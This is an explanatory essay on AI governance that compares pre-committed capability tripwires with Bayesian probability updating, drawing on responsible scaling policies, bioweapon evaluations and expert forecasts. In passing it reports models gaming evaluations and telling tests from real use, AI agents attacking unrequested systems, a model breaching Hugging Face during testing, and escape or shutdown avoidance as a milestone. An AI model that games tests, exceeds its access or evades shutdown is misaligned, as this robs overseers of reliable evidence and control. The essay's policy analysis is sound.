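# Pre-committed tripwires and probability updating in AI policy

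## Two ways to decide when to act on AI risk

Companies that build advanced AI models and the governments that oversee them have to decide when to tighten safeguards, slow development or stop it, usually without knowing whether the next model will be dangerous. They can use two broad methods. With a pre-committed tripwire, they name in advance an observable event and the action they will take if it happens. With probability updating, they estimate how likely the danger is, revise the estimate as evidence arrives, and act on the current estimate.

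Acting too early and acting too late on AI risk are both harmful. Safeguards take money and staff, and delay holds back useful applications in medicine and science. Acting late can be worse, because some steps are irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that moves too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with some of the same contributors, took a firmer position, holding that the costs of being unprepared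 "far outweigh those of premature preparation". That is easy to accept when preparation means writing plans and running tests, but much harder when it means holding back a finished model.

### One danger under both methods

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who can use the model. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) examines this danger in detail.

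A developer using the first method starts by choosing a milestone, an observable event or test result that marks a possible stage in AI development. Karnofsky's milestone is a model whose coaching could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines an amateur with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. The milestone becomes a tripwire once the developer attaches an action to it. In this case the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

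Nobody can test for this milestone directly, because that would mean having amateurs try to build real weapons. Developers rely instead on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In the cheap ones, the model answers questions about biology. In the expensive ones, novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism, and developers compare the results of those who have the model's help with those who do not. A model that fails the cheap test is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that passes might still be of little use to a real attacker.

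A government adviser using the second method starts from a prior, the probability held before the new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser sees a 5 per cent chance that the new model could guide a novice through the whole process. The model then passes a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. The adviser judges that a dangerous model would pass nine times in ten and a harmless one three times in ten, so a pass is three times as likely if the model is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises the estimate from 5 per cent to about 14. This revised figure, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If a trial with novices then produces a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless, the estimate rises to about 39 per cent.

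Whether to act at 14 or 39 per cent depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do $20 billion of damage on average, and that safeguards costing $4 billion would prevent nearly all of it. The safeguards are worth having once the probability that the model is dangerous passes roughly 20 per cent. The adviser would therefore allow release without safeguards after the first result (14 per cent) and insist on them after the second (39 per cent).

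Both methods weigh benefits against downsides, but at different times. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a capability deserves a tripwire only if, in principle, the safeguards' reduction in expected damage would outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. After that, the developer only has to find out whether a model has reached the capability. An adviser who updates a probability repeats the weighing with every new result, and can also use evidence unrelated to whether the capability has been reached. For example, Karnofsky grants in an earlier paper that sufficient controls on technologies such as DNA synthesis could defeat even an attacker with expert advice. If governments tightened those controls, the adviser's estimate of the risk would fall, but a tripwire worded purely in terms of the model's abilities would still fire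 at the same point.

People with very different priors can agree to the same tripwire, which gives tripwires a political advantage over updating. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic". People who expect dangerous capabilities soon also expect the safeguards soon, while people who think the danger is imaginary expect the tripwire never to be triggered and lose only the cost of planning and testing. Under updating, two advisers with priors of 0.1 and 30 per cent could agree on what every test result means and still recommend opposite policies for years. But even with a tripwire, both camps must still agree on where to set it and what counts as crossing it.

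### From the first scaling policy to the pacing debate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) set out "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. The company promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It defined the level that applied at the time and the next one up, and left the higher levels to be defined later. It credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the testing group now known as METR.

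Governments took up similar ideas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific responses. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They also asked the major companies to make "if-then" commitments to cover the period until regulation was ready.

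The broadest set of pledges came the same month, at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. The UK government reported that 27 nations had also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

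Karnofsky's two papers, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September and December 2024, set out the idea in general terms and gave it a vocabulary. He took the phrase "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper and used "tripwire" for the capability that triggers a commitment. He was an interested party, since he had worked with METR on the original concept and, as he discloses, is married to Anthropic's president.

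In a retrospective, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. It adds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Anthropic published its retrospective alongside a rewritten policy that dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause.

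The question came up again in the autumn of 2026, this time about the speed of the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to moderate the rate at which they make models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He was updating informally, without numbers. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something much closer to a tripwire. According to the summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits on measured capability and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.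 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, a question that applies to both methods.

### Mixed forms

Hardly anyone uses either method in its pure form. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or several other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. The paper found that companies seemed to use only capability thresholds, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes capability as a common proxy for risk. A company that did fix a risk threshold in advance would be combining the two methods, because its tripwire would fire when an updated probability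 got too high.

Even the first RSP allowed, in a footnote, for a model's safety level to be lowered later if society's defences improved. When the biological tripwire came into play, Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025. Several other companies also added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Read literally, the tripwire had not clearly fired. The developers acted because they could no longer consider the danger improbable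 enough, so they were judging probability within a policy built from tripwires.

Probability updating also uses thresholds. An adviser who acts when the estimated risk reaches 20 per cent has set a threshold, even if it changes whenever the estimated costs change.

### Four questions for comparing the methods

Most real policies combine the two methods, so it matters what each contributes and where it goes wrong. The methods can be compared by how often each leads people to act unnecessarily, what each misses, how easily interested parties can game it, and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to it.

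The usual complaint against tripwires is that they can trigger unnecessary action. Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over "red lines", thresholds that trigger a large response from developers or governments. One warned that setting them too early could handicap beneficial development. Probability updating has the same problem, since an adviser whose prior probability of danger is too high will also restrict harmless models.

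Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so a tripwire may fail to fire when it should. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments also suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents. Updating can in principle capture a slow build-up, if somebody is watching for it and will act on a shift of a few percentage points.

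The two methods can be gamed in different ways. People can exploit the wording of a precise tripwire. Precision has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, as one participant in the interview study put it. Whoever sets the prior and decides how much each result should count can game updating, and a company with a product to launch has an obvious motive to choose low numbers. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which distorts the evidence for both methods.

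Tripwires start with an advantage in accountability, because outsiders can check them more easily than a probability that a company has estimated in private. The Seoul signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached, and the 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk call for thresholds specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. In the interview study, a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". But a published tripwire binds nobody unless someone enforces it. Transformer cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI and argues that companies under competitive pressure will ignore their promises unless they are made to keep them. Karnofsky, a leading advocate of if-then commitments, does not expect voluntary ones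 to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

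## How an if-then commitment is built

The short form of an if-then commitment, "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", leaves out most of what determines whether it works. Somebody has to explain how the capability would lead to harm, find a test for the capability, set the trigger early enough and define the response. Somebody also has to decide when a model has reached the trigger, and when the commitment lapses or changes. Karnofsky's example of weapons advice shows what each part involves.

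### From threat model to milestone

A threat model is an account of how a capability would lead to harm. In the weapons example, it is a chain of three claims: a person with the right experience can make certain weapons on a modest budget and without rare materials; that person could coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video; and a model could take the coach's place. When Karnofsky wrote, researchers were still testing the claim about remote coaching. If it turned out to be false, perhaps because laboratory skills can't be taught by chat, a model could pass the milestone without making anyone more dangerous.

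In his second paper, Karnofsky sets conditions that a capability must meet to warrant a tripwire. He looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after society takes countermeasures in response to the capability. AI-assisted fraud might fail this condition, because banks would spend more on detection after the first incidents. The safeguards also have to be difficult. If a developer can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the risk looks plausible, and a tripwire adds nothing. Finally, the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be precise enough for someone to design a test from it.

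He arrives at six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this type
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
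- automating or dramatically accelerating research and development on AI itself

The companies set thresholds for different capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in positions where sabotage could be catastrophic. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, does cover cybersecurity, as one of the three areas of capability it tracks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person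 guiding each step.

Testers can apply a numerical threshold more consistently than a vaguely worded one. Karnofsky suggests a success rate above 10 per cent for an amateur with a stated budget and schedule. Anthropic's threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework similarly referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert". Two honest testers with the same results could disagree about whether a model's help was significant.

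### Milestones taken from a scenario

Other milestones come from scenarios of how AI development will unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its stages run from AI that automates coding to AI that automates research, and then to systems far beyond human ability. Observers can compare the timeline of such a scenario with events. Mowshowitz (2026) did this in November in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and judged the acceleration of research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

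These stages work as tripwires only if the rest of the predicted sequence holds. Suppose a government plans to act when AI has fully automated coding, expecting automated research to follow a year later. If companies speed up research while human engineers still check the code, the warning will come after the speedup instead of before it. Danger may also come without AI first automating research, as it did in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

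A milestone drawn from a threat model depends less on the order in which capabilities arrive. An AI model that can coach a novice through making a weapon is dangerous whether it arrives before or after automated coding. But even Karnofsky's list makes some assumptions about order. He leaves out several capabilities because another seems to give good early warning of them, and he uses automated AI research as the stand-in for automated research in general.

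Anthropic reduces the problem by defining two ways to cross its automated-research threshold. The first is a model that can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. The second measures the feared effect, so it does not matter which jobs AI takes over first. Anthropic had learned from a mistake in its 2023 policy, which used a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger, partly to have some threshold in place while the company worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it downgraded this trigger to a prompt for further testing because it had decided that the abilities it had described did not call for stricter safeguards.

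### The ladder of tests

The ideal test of the weapons milestone would have novices try to build a real weapon, which is out of the question. Karnofsky starts from that test and moves to cheaper, less realistic ones.

The laboratory trials with harmless organisms are one step down. The step below them is an experiment without any AI model. A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over Slack, while a control group works alone. This can show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and it may show whether the threat model is right, but it cannot show what any existing model can do. The transcripts then supply material for faster tests. For example, a test might give a model a photograph that a participant took of a project in progress and require it to diagnose the problem as the expert did. Sets of questions about chemistry and biology form the bottom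 step.

Each quick test is meant to be strictly easier than the real task, so it is reassuring if the model fails. If the model passes, the tester moves on to a harder test. Karnofsky calls the hardest practical test a "limit eval". In the weapons case, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Once a model does well on that, no practical test could offer reassurance, and he argues that the developer should assume the capability may well be present and act.

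The reasoning works only if a failure reflects a real lack of ability. A capable model may do badly because testers prompted it poorly or withheld useful tools. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A model may also do well by recalling similar problems from its training data.

In the same month, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it began using whatever evidence it had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This probably produces better evidence, but outsiders no longer know beforehand which result would set off the tripwire.

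### How lead time sets the buffer

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for the dangerous level before starting will finish too late. The tripwire has to sit lower by as much as the capability will grow in the meantime. Suppose a capability measure doubles every 4 months and the safeguards take 12 months. The measure will double three times while the engineers work, so the tripwire must sit at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the measure doubles every 2 months, it will double six times, and the tripwire must sit at one sixty-fourth. In general:

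tripwire level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Gaps between tests lengthen the lead time. A developer that tests every six months may discover a crossing almost six months late, which would extend a 12-month lead time to almost 18 months. The table gives the tripwire as a fraction of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | 6 months' lead time | 12 months' lead time | 18 months' lead time |
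|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 1/3 | 1/8 | about 1/23 |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 2 months | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/512 |

A change from the top row to the bottom one is realistic. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency that rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, which means doubling roughly every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8. METR, the testing group, studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If a measure that used to double every 4 months sped up by those factors, a tripwire with 12 months' lead time would have to move from 1/8 to between 1/15 and 1/512. The buffer is hard to set in advance because it is so sensitive to an uncertain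 growth rate.

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If that measure grows 9-fold a year, the buffer lasts just under ten months, and at 81-fold growth it lasts less than five. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and it dropped the figure because the science of evaluations could not support confident predictions. Version 3.4 of the policy has no numerical buffer. For automated research, a forecast serves the same purpose, because Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress.

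Weapons advice poses a further difficulty because the ability to coach a novice has no natural unit, so nobody knows what one eighth of it would look like. A developer can rely on a different measure, such as the computing power used in training, or act when a model passes a test known to be easier than the real task. Karnofsky uses the second method to build in a buffer.

The other way to gain room is to prepare the safeguards sooner. If the doubling time halves, halving the lead time exactly offsets it. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals partly for this purpose. In February 2026 it set a goal of becoming at least as good as the outside hackers it pays at finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The work still took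 seven and a half months, in which a measure that doubles every 2 months would grow more than thirteenfold.

### The required response

The response Karnofsky describes requires the developer to keep the advice from users and the weights from terrorists, but lets it choose the methods. The developer might train the model to refuse, use a second AI system to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. A red team then tries to defeat these measures and approves them only if it fails. Security for the weights is harder to specify, because a single weakness can undo the other protections, but the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on what it takes to keep out different types of attacker.

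A list of controls would be easier to check but would go out of date sooner. The three companies have weighed these two concerns differently, as the table shows. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since 2024, so its row describes an older version.

| Policy | What the text fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | For weapons advice, safeguards at least as strong as those it activated in May 2025, including filters, access controls, red-teaming and security measures | Whether these are enough, and whether to delay a model if they are not |
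| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How sure the company must be that the safeguards work |
| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | A hold on deployment or development, or additional protocols, if safeguards are not ready | Which safeguards go with which capability |

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not state any level of assurance.

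Anthropic is the most specific of the three about its own measures, but it no longer ties them to a general promise to stop. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The company's own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, stronger red-teaming and published risk reports, and does not include a pause.

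In 2026 the companies went beyond these texts. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its plan for automated research had not required this. After OpenAI found that Astra might be at the Critical level, it put its largest training run on hold and paused about two weeks of other training. Constantin describes a new monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. This new if-then commitment uses an existing model as its threshold, so OpenAI does not have to describe a capability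 in words.

Most of these responses apply to a particular model and do not limit how quickly the next one arrives. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic accepted in October that policies on dangerous releases may also need to cover the pace of research.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, learn of it afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is required once a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and has important redactions.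 The reviewers publish their opinion, but the company still makes the decision.

Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend heavily on who is judging, as it did with the automated-research threshold in November 2026. On 5 November, METR (2026) agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in an accompanying document that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".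 A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Outsiders could do little to settle the matter. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will examine its models and safeguards.

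A commitment also needs a standard of proof, and OpenAI applied a cautious one to Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began to respond. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, so waiting for that conclusion would have delayed its response by more than three weeks. Quick tests for weapons advice can rule a capability out but never establish it, so the choice of standard may matter more there than the wording of the milestone.

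### Escape clauses

A company that keeps its promise while a rival ignores the danger may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Karnofsky therefore suggests a clause releasing a company from its commitments if someone who does not share them is close to building more capable models. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports a narrower version, in which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Once a rival's unprotected model is public, terrorists can get weapons advice from it, and one company's safeguards achieve less. But while the rival is only close to building its model, those safeguards still keep the advice out of reach, and dropping them would create the danger immediately.

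Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy reverses the usual escape clause. The company promises to delay a model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, or when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show their own models to be safe and its own precautions fall short of theirs. An ordinary escape clause leaves a promise in force until someone shows that a rival is misbehaving, whereas Anthropic's promise takes effect only once someone shows that rivals are far behind or behaving well. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The promise also covers only models past the automated-research threshold. It would not apply to a model that had crossed only Karnofsky's weapons tripwire, although Anthropic states that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

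### Revision

Karnofsky regards today's tripwires as educated guesses and expects many current tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two, so a commitment needs a way to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a log of the changes, but it may publish on the day the version takes effect, so outsiders are not guaranteed advance notice.

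The log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Four came within five months after the February 2026 rewrite, and two of those redefined the automated-research threshold. In the July version, Anthropic made clear that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its own framework, less than two weeks after finding that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level.

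A company may revise a commitment to correct a mistake or to get out of an inconvenient promise, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Anthropic's rule for distinguishing the two applies only to its roadmap. The company will try not to weaken a roadmap goal simply because it has failed to reach it. The policy's procedure for changing the thresholds includes no similar rule.

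## How probability updating would guide policy

The tests that developers run for an if-then commitment can also feed a running estimate of danger. For a tripwire, all that matters is whether the result crosses the line. For an estimate, what matters is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the result was if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent is one chance for and nine against, written 1:9, and Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

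posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

### One model, three results

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model gives a novice real help with a weapon. The model passes a test of written knowledge. The adviser thinks a dangerous model would pass this test 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 45 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The model then passes a test of expert troubleshooting, for which the adviser's figures are 90 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 3. Finally, a laboratory trial shows no clear difference between novices who had the model and novices who did not. The adviser thinks a trial of that size would show no clear difference 45 per cent of the time if the model's help were real and 90 per cent of the time if the model were useless, so the ratio is 0.5.

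| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 1:9 | 10% |
| Passes the knowledge test | 2 | 2:9 | 18% |
| Passes the troubleshooting test | 3 | 6:9 | 40% |
| Laboratory trial shows no clear effect | 0.5 | 3:9 | 25% |

The estimate ends above its starting point because the two passes multiplied the odds by six and the trial only halved them. A larger trial with the same result would lower the estimate further. If it would miss real help only 9 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.1 and the final estimate about 6 per cent. The second result would have triggered a tripwire attached to the troubleshooting test, and the trial would have reset it only if the commitment had a rule for that.

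### Why the ratios come first

The adviser should settle each ratio before seeing the result. Once a model has passed, a company that wants to launch it can argue that any modern model would have passed, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. If the model had failed, the same company might well have cited the failure as reassurance. These arguments are inconsistent, because if dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, they also fail equally often, and a failure is no evidence of safety.

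Stating pass rates before a test settles how much either result should change the estimate. With rates of 90 and 45 per cent, a pass on the knowledge test raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 18, and a failure would have cut it to 2. Before the test, the two results are about equally likely, so the possible new estimates average 10 per cent, the same as the starting estimate. With any consistent set of ratios, the average weighted by the probability of each result equals the starting estimate. An adviser who expects the next result to raise or lower the estimate on average should therefore have adjusted it already.

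Overlapping tests cause a different error. The example treats the two tests as independent, but a model that knows a lot of virology will tend to do well on both. The ratio for the troubleshooting test should therefore compare only models that have already passed the knowledge test. If 60 per cent of the harmless models in that group would pass, instead of 30 per cent, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the estimate after both tests is 25 per cent instead of 40 per cent. If the second test merely repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 18 per cent, but an adviser who counts the result twice will report 31 per cent. Developers run many quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing ten of them provides much less evidence than passing ten independent tests would.

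### Expert estimates of biological risk

In AI policy, the probabilities come mostly from expert panels, forecasting models, and conditional forecasts, in which people estimate the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Policymakers rely on these sources because nobody has a set of known dangerous models from which to count pass rates.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a panel of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The panelists estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts, estimating the same probability under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

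The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 5. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems and was written with the help of 57 virologists.

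Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The panel also estimated how far safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Policymakers can use such estimates to compare measures.

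If the experts had followed their own conditional forecasts, the estimate should have risen to about 1.5 per cent once o3 met the condition. But when the institute asked a different panel a similar question some months after the o3 result, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The panels may have differed, or the second may have doubted that a model that scores well on a written test would help a novice much in the laboratory.

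That doubt turned out to be reasonable. The second panel forecast the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

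The forecasters had said beforehand how various results would change their view of the risk, as Bayes' rule requires. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. A positive result would have moved them further. They put the risk at 0.7 per cent if, in a later trial, a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded and still only 5 per cent of the others, and at 1.3 per cent if half of those with AI succeeded.

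*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links test results to risk more explicitly. It converts capability evaluations into an estimate of the yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers might cause, and compares that estimate with those of six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments). Readers who disagree with the result can look for the assumption that led to it.

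### Milestones that would change people's minds

Conditional forecasts can also show which milestones are worth watching. A milestone is informative if people are unsure whether it will occur and would change their estimate of the risk substantially once they knew. A milestone that would double the estimated risk but has almost no chance of happening is of little use to a regulator.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such milestones by interviewing AI experts and turning their answers into simplified networks of linked questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, by this measure, the average question due for an answer in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions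 on two forecasting platforms. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the milestones the public follows most closely may provide little information about the dangers that matter most. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the best questions to public forecasting and paired each with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

In the spring of 2023 the institute also tried the approach on people who disagreed strongly, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20 per cent, and the sceptics' as 0.12 per cent. The two groups searched together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts most. One of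 the strongest was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

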